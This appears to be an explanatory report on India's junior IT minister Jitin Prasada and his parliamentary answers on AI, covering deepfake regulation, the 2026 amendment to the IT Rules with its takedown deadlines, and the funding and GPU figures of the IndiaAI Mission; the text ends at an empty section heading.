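# Jitin Prasada as India's Minister of State for Electronics and IT: the record on AI

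## What is Prasada's job, and what is a written answer to Parliament worth?

Jitin Prasada belongs to India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). He represents Pilibhit, in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh, in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. Since 10 June 2024 he has been a Minister of State, or junior minister, in both the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for internet and AI policy, and the Ministry of Commerce and Industry. Most of his public record on AI consists of written answers to members of Parliament. They deal with deepfakes, the duties of online platforms, the IndiaAI Mission (the government's programme for AI computing capacity, models and skills) and whether India should regulate AI. Newspapers tend to report these answers as the minister's own statements. How much weight to give them depends on what a junior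 minister can decide and how questions in Parliament work.

### A junior minister in two ministries

Prasada succeeded Rajeev Chandrasekhar at MeitY and Anupriya Patel at Commerce and Industry. He had already held junior posts for steel, petroleum, road transport and education between 2008 and 2014, as a member of the Congress party in governments led by Manmohan Singh. He moved to the BJP in June 2021 and was a minister in Uttar Pradesh's government until he returned to the national government.

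A cabinet minister heads a ministry and sits in the Union Cabinet, the inner group of ministers that takes the government's main decisions. Some Ministers of State have "independent charge", which means they run a ministry or department with no cabinet minister above them. Prasada does not have independent charge, and serves under Ashwini Vaishnaw at MeitY and Piyush Goyal at Commerce and Industry. The government's rules of business leave a ministry's decisions to the minister in charge, or to people acting on that minister's directions, so Prasada handles whatever his cabinet ministers delegate to him. That could be a great deal or very little, and outsiders mostly cannot tell which.

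Several people and bodies share responsibility for AI policy at MeitY, and Prasada is not the most obvious of them. Vaishnaw has the political responsibility. The ministry's secretary, its most senior civil servant, runs the department and advises both ministers. The IndiaAI Independent Business Division carries out the IndiaAI Mission. In August 2024 the division, not a minister, published the call for companies to offer AI chips to the programme, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). The Cabinet made the largest decision when it approved the mission on 7 March 2024, three months before Prasada took office.

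The two portfolios sometimes overlap. In September 2026 Prasada led India's delegation to a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which the US Department of Commerce co-hosted. Odisha Diary's *Union Minister of State Jitin Prasada participates in the G20 Innovation Ministers’* (2026) refers to him by both titles.

### How a question becomes an answer

Parliament normally sits for three sessions a year, according to *Parliamentary Procedure*, a text from ISTM, the government's training institute for civil servants. The budget session runs from February to May, the monsoon session is in July and August, and the winter session is in November and December. During a session, members of the Lok Sabha and of the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, can put questions to any ministry.

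A member of Parliament writes a question, usually in lettered parts, and submits it at least 15 days ahead. It opens with a set formula addressed to the minister in charge, even if another minister replies. The member also chooses whether the question is starred or unstarred. A starred question, marked with an asterisk beside its number, is listed for oral answer, and members may ask follow-ups on the floor. An unstarred question gets only a written reply. The staff of the house check that the question is admissible, and a ballot decides which questions go on the day's list.

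The ministry division that handles the subject then usually drafts the reply, senior civil servants clear it, and a minister approves it. The printed version carries that minister's name and title. The government was answering 250 questions every sitting day when The Hans India (2016) described the system, so ministers can hardly be writing the replies themselves. "Prasada said" will therefore often mean that the ministry said something and Prasada put his name to it. He is still answerable for the words, but they are poor evidence of what he personally thinks about AI.

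Vaishnaw's name generally goes on MeitY's answers to starred questions and Prasada's on its answers to unstarred ones, though a junior minister can stand in for the cabinet minister on the floor. In a starred question from 7 February 2025, for example, Rajya Sabha member Kartikeya Sharma asked about the state of India's AI hardware, the delivery schedule for 10,000 AI chips under the IndiaAI Mission, and the number of skilled workers the country would need over the next two years. Vaishnaw's formal answer was one line, saying that a statement lay on the table of the house. The statement ran to several pages with annexes and addressed all three parts of the question together.

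Vaishnaw began his statement with rankings that Sharma had not asked for, including one from Stanford University that put India in the top four countries for AI. He reported how many chips the bidding companies had offered and how many they had already installed, but gave no delivery dates for the rest. He also cited a forecast from NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association, that the country's AI workforce would grow from between 600,000 and 650,000 people in 2022 to more than 1.25 million in 2027. That is a forecast of how many workers will be available, whereas Sharma had asked how many India would need, and over a different period.

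The figure for installed chips may well have been more useful than a timetable. But when an answer leaves a gap, a starred question lets members point it out in the chamber. Most of what Prasada has told Parliament about AI came in reply to unstarred questions, where a member has to file another question and wait for another turn to pursue the gap.

### When Parliament can hold a minister to an answer

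If a minister's answer includes a promise that requires the government to report back to the house, Parliament treats the promise as an "assurance". According to the Committee on Government Assurances (2021), the Lok Sabha committee that follows up such promises, these can be undertakings to consider a matter, take action, or supply information later. The Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs says ministers give assurances mainly because they lack the facts on the day and promise to provide them later. It also keeps a list, approved by the assurance committees of both houses, of expressions that normally count as assurances, such as "The matter is under consideration".

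According to the *Policy Paper on Government Assurances in Parliament* (2024) from NLC Bharat, a forum for Indian legislators, the Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs and the Lok Sabha's secretariat separately draw up lists of assurances. The Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs compiles its list from the debates and sends it to the secretariat within a week. The two then reconcile their lists and inform the ministry that made the promise. That ministry has three months from the date of the promise to carry it out, but it can ask for more time or ask the committee to drop the assurance.

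In practice, ministries have not kept strictly to the deadline. The Hans India reported in 2016 that 58% of the assurances given to the then-sitting Lok Sabha were still pending, down from 80% in an earlier count. Those figures are ten years old and cover every ministry, so they don't directly measure MeitY's record under Vaishnaw and Prasada. They do suggest that ministries treat an assurance more as one item on a long list than as a binding commitment.

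A more basic limit is that the system only covers promises, and officials know which phrases count as promises. The chapter *Assurances*, in an older edition of the government's manual on parliamentary work, tells everyone concerned to use the listed expressions only when they mean to give an assurance. A ministry can follow this advice to keep its promises or to avoid making them. On 30 July 2026, for example, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the government was "cognizant" of cyber threats that use AI, a reply covered in Webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026). That statement doesn't commit the government to any action, so a committee would have nothing to follow up. The same is true of a reply that only describes existing law.

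A written answer also does not change the law. Parliament makes law by passing Acts, and a ministry makes rules under those Acts by publishing a formal notification. If Prasada told the Lok Sabha that platforms must do something that neither an Act nor a rule requires, the platforms would not have to do it. A written answer does provide a dated official position with a minister's name under it, and a minister who deliberately misleads a house risks proceedings for breach of privilege. It is therefore fairly good evidence of what the government was prepared to say on a given day. It is much weaker evidence that a programme works or that anyone has enforced a rule. Judging those things requires looking at the budget, the rules and what happened afterwards.

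### What members asked about AI in the winter of 2024

CeRAI's *Indian MPs are also curious about AI* tries to survey the AI questions from the whole winter session of 25 November to 20 December 2024, about half a year into Prasada's term. CeRAI is the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai. Its researchers searched the websites of both houses for terms such as "Artificial Intelligence", "Machine Learning" and "IndiaAI Mission", and also went through the published lists of questions. The essay gives the total as "about 80-100" in the body and about 100 in the note on method. The count is rough and could have missed a question about deepfakes that used none of the search terms.

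Members put questions about AI to several ministries. They asked the Ministry of Law and Justice about AI translation of court judgments, the railways about their use of AI (which includes systems that detect elephants near the tracks), the agriculture ministry about its tools for farmers, and the labour ministry about jobs. They asked MeitY about regulation, synthetic media, privacy, the IndiaAI Mission and a possible AI safety institute. CeRAI did not break the total down by ministry, and it attributed MeitY's replies to the ministry without naming a minister, so the study does not show how many of those replies were Prasada's.

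CeRAI also did not check whether the ministries' replies answered the questions or whether their facts were right, but a reader can judge some of this from its summaries. MeitY was asked whether the safety institute would be an advisory body rather than a regulator, and whether the government had settled how to choose its members. The ministry replied that it was aware of the need for guardrails and had held a consultation, which answers neither question. When asked about data breaches and misuse of personal information linked to AI, the ministry said that the national crime records bureau had no information. That short reply does answer the question, and it suggests that the bureau was not counting such cases separately.

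On regulation, MeitY pointed members to an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser to the prime minister, another place outside Prasada's office where AI policy was taking shape. The study's description of YuvAi, a training scheme that MeitY runs with the technology company Meta and a national council for technical education, matches almost phrase for phrase the one in Vaishnaw's statement to the Rajya Sabha of February 2025. Officials seem to reuse stock paragraphs under different ministers' names, so the repetition of a claim in these answers does not independently confirm it.

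Many of MeitY's replies on harmful content rely on the "safe harbour" rule in section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000. Under this rule, an intermediary, which is a service that stores or transmits other people's content, such as a social media platform, is not liable for what its users post as long as it carries out "due diligence". The Act and the IT Rules of 2021 set out the steps this requires. Among other things, the intermediary must tell users in its terms of service what they may not upload, and it must act quickly to take down unlawful content, including impersonation and deliberate misinformation. A platform that neglects these steps can lose safe harbour. It can then face action under whatever other law the content breaks, though it is not automatically guilty of anything.

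### Prasada's position in December 2026

Talk of a cabinet reshuffle continued through the second half of 2026. In August, The Week's *Cabinet reshuffle* (2026) reported that the petroleum minister, Hardeep Singh Puri, might lose his place and that Goyal, Prasada's superior at Commerce and Industry, would probably keep his. On 19 November, the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) counted 68 members in the council of ministers and 13 vacancies. Four ministers had resigned between June and October, but Prasada was not among them. Two of the four, George Kurian and Ravneet Singh Bittu, left after their terms in the Rajya Sabha ended. Prasada sits in the Lok Sabha, so this cannot happen to him. Another junior minister resigned on 30 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Union minister of state BL Verma resigns from council of ministers* (2026).

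As of 5 December 2026, Prasada still held both posts, but he may not keep them for long. Patrika expected a reshuffle at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and said the coming state elections might pull some ministers into party work. Prasada's home state, Uttar Pradesh, is among the states that vote.

By then, his record in Parliament had not changed for months. Both houses adjourned on 13 August and did not meet again until 30 November (Hindustan Times, *Parliament’s shortest winter session since 2014 draws criticism from Opposition leaders*, 2026). They then sat for four days without Question Hour, the daily hour for members' questions (Hindustan Times, *No Question Hour, Zero Hour during special 4-day Parliament sitting*, 2026). The last Question Hour of the monsoon session was therefore no later than 13 August. Members' next regular chance to question MeitY is the short winter session,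 from 21 to 30 December (Prokerala, *Winter Session of Parliament to commence on Dec 21*).

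## What has Prasada told Parliament about deepfakes and the duties of platforms?

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Members began asking Prasada about deepfakes within weeks of his appointment, and through 2024 and 2025 he mostly told them that existing law already dealt with the problem. In February 2026 MeitY amended the IT Rules to cover AI-made content explicitly and gave platforms far less time to remove unlawful posts. Since then his answers have mainly described the new rules.

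### From July 2024 to the end of 2025

In July 2024 Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the IT Rules already required platforms to act against deepfakes and other false information, and that any that failed to do so would lose safe harbour. The IANS report *Centre to ensure safe & trusted AI, Internet platforms must curb deepfakes* (2024) said the government had made this clear "once again". Prasada's predecessor, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had indeed told Parliament the same thing at least twice in the previous eight months.

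Prasada's written reply of 31 July seemed to go further, saying that the ministry was receiving input on changes to existing laws and on "the need to introduce fresh legislation". This phrase is weak evidence that anyone was drafting a deepfake law in July 2024, because Chandrasekhar had already used it on 7 February 2024, in the answer printed as MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024). There it was part of a general description of how the ministry consults people, and the next sentence gave the IT Rules of 2021 as the result. Nagar (2024), in *Govt consulting stakeholders on framing fresh legislation to combat deepfake menace*, took Prasada's use of the phrase as a sign that a new law was under discussion, and separately reported that the ministry was said to be working on an AI law with watermarks and labels. Eighteen months later, the government amended the existing rules instead.

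On 29 November 2024 Iranna Kadadi, a member of the Rajya Sabha, asked what the government was doing about deepfakes and which new laws or regulations it was considering. Prasada answered both parts together in a reply published as MeitY's *Initiatives to Counter Deepfake Technology* (2024). He listed the relevant offences in the Information Technology Act, including identity theft, impersonation and violation of privacy. He said the Act treats AI-made material like any other, so someone who cheats people with a deepfake commits the same offence as someone who does it by other means. He added that users could complain to a platform's grievance officer and then appeal to a government-appointed Grievance Appellate Committee, and he mentioned the ministry's advisories to platforms. He did not say what new laws the government was considering, and his reply no longer included the line about fresh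 legislation.

In a 2025 Rajya Sabha reply covered in Tech Observer's *India strengthens cyber laws and institutions to combat deepfakes, says Jitin Prasada*, Prasada expanded the list to include the data protection act of 2023, the new criminal code, the national cybercrime centre, the computer emergency response team and several awareness days. Digital Terminal's *India’s Cyber Defences Ready to Counter Deepfakes and Digital Threats*, which seems to cover the same reply, reports that the government called this framework "well-equipped" for evolving online harms. In another reply, covered in Siasat's *Deepfakes*, Prasada told the Rajya Sabha that the ministry had again advised platforms to curb malicious "synthetic media".

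These answers are a useful guide to which law applies and where to complain, but they contain much less about whether the law was working. The ministry evidently thought it needed changing, since it published draft amendments on synthetic content in October 2025. Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha about that draft while the consultation was still open, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy*. He presented the 36-hour limit for removing content after an official notice as part of giving the law "more teeth", and his ministry soon cut that limit to three hours.

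### Whose words are they?

Much of the wording in Prasada's answers predates his appointment. Chandrasekhar's answer of February 2024 and Prasada's of November 2024 both describe deepfakes as "another form of misinformation powered by" AI. Chandrasekhar's warning about safe harbour, which began "In case of failure of the intermediaries to observe the legal obligations", appears almost word for word in the agency report of Prasada's July 2024 answer.

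Prasada's July 2024 sentence on safe harbour is standard government text. L. Murugan, the junior minister for information and broadcasting, used a nearly identical one in a written reply to the Lok Sabha on obscene content on 5 August 2026. His version, as quoted in IANS's *Govt to ensure internet remains free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026), even includes the same phrase, "any extant law".

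Prasada's answer of November 2024 differed somewhat in tone from Chandrasekhar's in February. Chandrasekhar had called AI a "Kinetic Enabler" of the digital economy and promised "zero tolerance" towards platforms that failed to comply. Prasada used neither phrase and left out the threat to safe harbour.

### The amendment of February 2026

MeitY notified the amendment on 10 February 2026 and brought it into force ten days later. It regulates what it calls "synthetically generated information". According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on a government information portal, the term has three elements:

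- The material is audio, visual or both.
- Someone has used a computer to create or alter it so that it appears real.
- It shows a person or event in a way that viewers would probably be unable to tell from the real thing.

The October draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), was much broader. It covered any computer-made or computer-altered "information" that reasonably appeared authentic or true, which would have included written text. The final definition leaves out pure text. According to MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, an FAQ that the ministry describes as guidance and not a legal document, the definition also excludes routine edits such as cropping and brightness correction, as well as subtitles, translations and face blurring.

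The rules then separate synthetic content that platforms must prevent from content that they may carry with a label. Freshfields, a law firm, lists four prohibited categories:

- child abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and obscene content
- false documents and electronic records
- content relating to explosives, arms or ammunition
- false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive

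The October draft did not include this list. A service that lets people make or share synthetic content must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to keep these categories out, as quoted in Mondaq's *India's New Deepfake Regulation*.

Other synthetic content needs a clear and prominent label, plus permanent metadata or a unique identifier so that people can trace its origin. A service may not offer a button that removes the watermark or exports the file without its metadata. The draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip. According to Supreme Today, critics including the industry association Nasscom called the draft too broad and technically difficult. The ministry dropped the minimum size.

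Before a user posts something, large social media platforms must also ask whether it is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and apply the label if the content is synthetic. This duty was already in the draft. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled or prohibited content counts as having failed in its due diligence.

Vaishnaw's public position went further than these rules. On 26 February he said nobody should generate synthetic content without the consent of the person whose face or voice it uses, according to News On AIR's *synthetic content should not be generated without consent of the person* (2026). The four prohibited categories do not cover all synthetic content made without consent, so a labelled parody of a politician could be lawful without the politician's permission if it is unlikely to deceive anyone.

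The deadlines changed as follows.

| What the platform receives | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or official notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other requests to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

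The October draft included none of these cuts. It proposed definitions and labels, so people who commented on it had no three-hour rule to object to.

In March 2026 MeitY proposed another amendment, this time about platforms' compliance with the ministry's clarifications, advisories and directions. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) set 14 April as the deadline for comments. The proposal matters for Prasada's earlier answers, which relied heavily on advisories. The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural". The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, academics and rights groups, called them substantive in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) and warned of more censorship and weaker due process.

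### An example: a fake nude image

If a woman finds an AI-made nude image of herself on a large platform and complains to its grievance officer at 9 p.m., the platform must remove the image by 11 p.m., within two hours of receiving the complaint. She does not need a court order or the police. Under the old rules, the platform would have had until 9 p.m. the next day.

She could also go to the police or a court. The three-hour deadline runs only from when the platform receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised officer. A police officer must be at least a deputy inspector general to issue one. For a single image, her own complaint should be quicker, since she doesn't have to wait for a senior officer to act. The official notice may help more if copies are spreading, because large platforms must now use automated tools to find and block exact copies of material already removed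 after such a notice. Neither deadline runs from the upload, so the image could be online for weeks before either applies.

If the platform misses the deadline, it risks losing safe harbour for that image. A prosecutor could then try to hold it responsible under the ordinary law, for example for publishing private images (up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 200,000 rupees) or for the more serious offence of publishing sexually explicit material. If the grievance officer rejects the woman's complaint, she can appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee.

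The platform must also act against the user who posted the image, which can mean closing the account while keeping the evidence, and it may have to reveal the user's identity to her or to the authorities. If the service that generated the image counts as an intermediary, it should have blocked the image.

### Is a chatbot an intermediary?

In July 2026, a member of the Lok Sabha asked the ministry whether generative AI services such as chatbots are intermediaries, and whether the government would issue separate guidelines for systems that direct users to other people's content and systems that produce their own. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) attributes the written reply of 29 July to Prasada. He said a service's status under the Act "depends upon the nature of the service provided", the functions it performs and the applicable law.

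This is probably right as a statement of law. "AI service" covers both a search tool that quotes web pages and an app that makes videos, and a single answer for the whole range would be a bad one. But the member had already drawn a distinction based on function and asked whether the ministry would adopt it. Prasada gave no test or example and did not commit the ministry to guidelines. He said the government was consulting and would take any legislation it found necessary through the usual procedure.

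Safe harbour covers only what other people post, and a chatbot's reply is at least partly the service's own product. If a chatbot company is not an intermediary, it has no safe harbour to lose, and the due diligence duties in the IT Rules, which bind intermediaries, may not apply to it either. Yet the February amendment places duties on intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic content, so its drafters must have thought that at least some of those tools qualify. The digital-rights group SFLC.in objects in *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026) that the amendment brings in AI creation tools by implication and blurs the line between an intermediary and ordinary online software.

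Ten days after Prasada's reply, the question had extended to social media platforms. Unnamed sources told IANS that the government was examining whether Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, still qualified as an intermediary, given how far its recommendation systems determine what people see (*Govt asks Meta to curb deepfakes and harmful AI-generated content* (2026)). If intermediary status depends on what a service does, the platforms the rules were written for could lose safe harbour.

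### Objections to the short deadlines

Around 1 billion Indians are online, according to *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026), so large platforms have a great many posts to judge. The Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital-rights group, said the new limits "eliminate any meaningful human review" and would push platforms to remove too much automatically. In a statement printed in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), the foundation also warned that the ban on deceptive depictions could cover satire and that platforms might reveal users' identities to complainants without a court order. According to Vikaspedia, such disclosure must follow due process and happen only where the law requires it. The foundation seems to have misread the two-hour limit, which it applied to orders of the appellate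 committees. The ministry applies that limit to complaints about nudity and impersonation.

SFLC.in shared the worry about deadlines but was less critical overall. It welcomed the exclusion of text, the distinction between lawful and unlawful synthetic content, and the decision to require platforms to do only what is technically feasible. It objected that the rules demand permanent labels without setting any standard, which it considers technically infeasible.

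The government replies that platforms can comply, and ThePrint quotes the argument that the legal requirement "is not something beyond their capability". According to SabrangIndia, the government has also said that platforms can act within minutes and that official requests make up a small share of all removals. This is persuasive for fake nude images, which a moderator can often recognise at once. It is much less persuasive for a political video or a disputed news report, because deciding whether the post is unlawful is harder than taking it down. A platform that could lose safe harbour by waiting has a strong reason to remove the post before making that decision.

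*India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The figures cover all unlawful content, not only deepfakes. Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of identical copies, not to more government orders. Under rule 4(4), large platforms previously had only to "endeavour" to use such detection, but the amendment made it an obligation. The new rules therefore probably caused the increase, but the total does not show how many of the restrictions were mistakes.

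The court cases include some possible mistakes. On 25 November an official in the youth wing of the opposition Congress party asked the Delhi High Court to strike down part of the automated-blocking mandate. According to the petition, Meta blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that carried the name or picture of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the Lok Sabha. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned until 18 January. Both accounts could be partly true, because if an official notice had once led to the removal of a photograph, software that looks for exact copies could block the same photograph in a harmless post.

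The legal news service LiveLaw (2026) has also gone to court, to challenge rule 4(4) and have two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings restored. The Delhi High Court issued notice on its petition on 19 November. In Bombay, the comedian Kunal Kamra is challenging a content-blocking amendment and Sahyog, the government portal that sends removal notices to platforms. The central government had still not filed its reply by mid-July, according to Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*. The platform X had earlier lost a Karnataka High Court case in which it argued that official notices were poorly reasoned.

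In October, a High Court held that natural justice requires users to be told about takedown orders, although the rules do not, as Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) explains. Prasada had told the Lok Sabha in August about Sahyog, the three-hour limit and the right of appeal, in a reply covered by IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, but a user who never learns of an order will find it hard to appeal.

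### Did the answers ever give numbers?

In December 2023 Vandana Chavan, a member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the government audited the number of cyber complaints and the time platforms took to remove content. Chandrasekhar's reply, printed as MeitY's *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023), gave the legal deadline of 24 hours but not how long removals took. Prasada's answers also lack figures. Neither his full reply of November 2024 nor the press reports of his other answers give the number of deepfake cases, deepfakes removed or penalties imposed on platforms. The omission in November 2024 is easier to excuse because Kadadi had not asked for figures.

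The figures Prasada gave were for government activity. In late July 2026 he told the Lok Sabha that the government had approved 13 projects on deepfake detection and held 6,650 cybersecurity workshops, which reached more than 1.137 million people, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). Murugan's reply a week later similarly cited money for police laboratories and training for more than 24,600 people.

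Some of the missing numbers may not exist, since the crime records bureau lacks data on AI-linked privacy cases. But the government does count removal notices, and according to official figures released in August 2026 and cited by Sinha, agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses in such notices between March and July, 82% of them from state authorities. The figures do not separate deepfakes from other unlawful content or show how often platforms met the three-hour limit.

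## What has Prasada reported about the IndiaAI Mission, and what do the figures show?

Prasada's answers on the IndiaAI Mission contain far more numbers than his answers on deepfakes. Most of these numbers are for what the government has approved, selected or signed up. The figures for money spent and chips in use are much lower, and come mainly from other documents.

### The seven pillars

The Cabinet gave the mission Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is 10 million, and the total was worth about $1.25 billion at the time. In December 2024 Prasada told Parliament how the ministry had divided the money. *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (Agrawal, 2024) reports his answer to the Lok Sabha, and *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (MeitY, 2024) is his reply to the Rajya Sabha later that month.

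| Pillar | What it pays for | Rs crore |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Cheap access to AI chips | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation Centre | AI models built in India | 1,971.37 |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI startups | 1,942.50 |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and training labs | 882.94 |
| Application Development | AI tools for public problems | 689.05 |
| Datasets Platform | A shared library of data and models | 199.55 |
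| Safe and Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible AI | 20.46 |

Overheads and contingency account for the remaining Rs 102.69 crore. In the Rajya Sabha question, Rajani Ashokrao Patil also asked how much the ministry had spent under each pillar and when it would deploy its first 10,000 chips. Prasada gave neither the spending nor a date. The ministry had closed the bidding only three weeks earlier, with offers from 19 companies.

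### Chips and their price

The chip count then rose quickly. In March 2025 Prasada reported that companies had offered 14,517 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). Storyboard18 later reported a total of more than 34,000 in *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. On 25 March 2026 Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the total was 38,231, IANS reported.

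These GPUs are "onboarded", meaning that private companies have agreed to rent them out through the mission's portal at a set price. The government doesn't own them, and they may not all have been running when ministers counted them. In mid-2025, Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* put the number installed at about half the number onboarded. The government is separately buying its own computing system for a data centre in Delhi, and plans a cluster of 3,000 GPUs for "sovereign and strategic" uses.

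In March 2026, Prasada gave the subsidised price as around Rs 65 per GPU per hour. A year earlier, he had said that the lowest bids averaged Rs 115 an hour and that the government would pay 40% of an eligible user's bill, which leaves Rs 69. So Rs 65 is probably a rounded average across many kinds of chip. The chips that developers need for large models cost more. The website veda.ng, which analysed the mission's finances in 2026, gives the lowest bid for an Nvidia H100 as Rs 153 an hour on demand, or about Rs 92 after the subsidy. For the newer B200, it gives Rs 323, or about Rs 194 subsidised.

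### How much computing have projects received?

By March 2026 the mission had approved 190 projects for subsidised computing. Government bodies had the most, with 78 (41%), although ministers usually present the scheme as help for startups and academia. Startups and other small businesses had 46, early-stage startups 30, academics and researchers 27, students five and early-stage researchers four.

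In August Prasada raised the total to 237 projects and said the mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours for them, or 9.318 million hours of one chip's time, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The 38,231 onboarded GPUs would supply that in about ten days if they all ran without pause. At Rs 65 an hour, users would pay about Rs 61 crore, and the government's 40% share would add roughly Rs 40 crore. The compute pillar is allocated more than Rs 4,500 crore.

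This suggests that the 237 projects need only a small part of the capacity that ministers advertise. The chips didn't necessarily stand idle the rest of the time, because providers may have rented them to other customers. The figures don't show how many of the sanctioned hours anyone has used.

The total probably also leaves out the biggest users. Sarvam AI, a startup building large models, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. That is nearly twice the figure for all 237 projects. The reported bill of Rs 246.71 crore is about Rs 138 an hour, close to the mission's H100 price, so the reported allocation is plausible. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by an Indian think tank, similarly found that over 85% of the compute subsidy had gone to model-builders.

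The number of GPUs in use would be a better measure. The Economic Times reported such figures from a letter IndiaAI sent to the providers, and veda.ng reproduces them. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. None of Prasada's reported answers includes the number in use.

### Too few chips or too few users?

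On 5 February 2026 Raghav Chadha, then an opposition Aam Aadmi Party member, told the Rajya Sabha that India's main constraint in AI was chips, not money or talent. He called a national pool of about 34,000 GPUs very small by world standards, and asked for targets, timelines and details of any diplomacy to secure supplies. Science minister Jitendra Singh replied for the government. According to Bizz Buzz's *GPU shortage choking India's AI dreams* (2026), he agreed that the concern was widely recognised, pointed to the mission's discounts of up to 40%, and said that developers of larger models could also get computing from other sources. The report mentions no targets or dates in his reply.

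Prasada alluded to this dependence in his answer of 25 March, when he said that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). He also said the government was supporting Indian processors and accelerators built on RISC-V, an open chip design. That might eventually reduce the dependence, but it would not help a company that needs chips this year.

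By October the government was describing the opposite problem, with a senior official saying in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government had agreed to let providers sell computing time abroad at commercial rates to keep them profitable until Indian demand grows. It still planned to add another 10,000 GPUs, this time by buying five years of computing time from the winning bidders and passing it on to applicants. If too few people apply, taxpayers rather than providers will bear much of the cost.

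Chadha and the official could both be right. Training a leading model takes thousands of the best chips working together for months, while the mission's pool is a mix of chips spread across more than a dozen companies. The pool can be too small for that job and still be larger than the currently approved users need.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues against giving chips priority at all, because computing gets cheaper without government help, whereas nobody but the government will collect good data in India's many languages. Computing gets 44% of the outlay and the datasets pillar gets under 2%. The ministry partly agrees with him, since it told Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that access to data was seen as the biggest obstacle to using AI at scale. But data can be valuable and still cost less than chips,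 so the budget shares alone don't prove that the ministry has its priorities wrong.

### How much money has the mission spent?

In its reply to unstarred question 1668 on 13 February 2026, MeitY told the Rajya Sabha that IndiaAI had received Rs 400.94 crore by 9 February. That is 3.9% of the outlay the Cabinet had approved almost two years earlier. *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (Tarry Singh, 2026) splits the sum into Rs 21.79 crore for the first financial year and Rs 379.15 crore for the second.

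Money received is not yet money spent. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published the ministry's spending figures in its March 2026 report on the budget (all in Rs crore):

| | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's request | 551.75 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Original budget | 551.75 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Revised budget | 173 | 800 | – |
| Spent | 19.24 | 256.86 by 31 December | – |

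Even if the ministry spent the full revised budget for 2025-26 and the full budget for 2026-27, total spending would reach only about Rs 1,819 crore by March 2027, or 17.5% of the outlay after three of the five years.

Committee members also complained about delays in obtaining the GPUs. Officials blamed the slow spending on the time needed to set up the organisation, consult people and write the operating guidelines, and said the work had "accelerated in recent months", according to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026). Singh says that when the government announced the mission, it had no established way of paying model-builders through equity stakes or grants tied to milestones.

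The GPU count can pass 38,000 while public spending stays low, because private companies buy the chips and the government mostly pays when an approved user rents one. For the same reason, the count is a poor measure of how much help Indian developers have received.

Some of the larger sums reported are commitments rather than payments. BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, has an allocation of Rs 1,058.52 crore, more than two and a half times what the whole mission had received by February 2026. Takshashila Institution describes over Rs 1,100 crore of compute subsidy as "disbursed", but this is probably the amount approved, since it also exceeds the cash IndiaAI had at the time.

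### Are the 12 larger models "language" or "multimodal" models?

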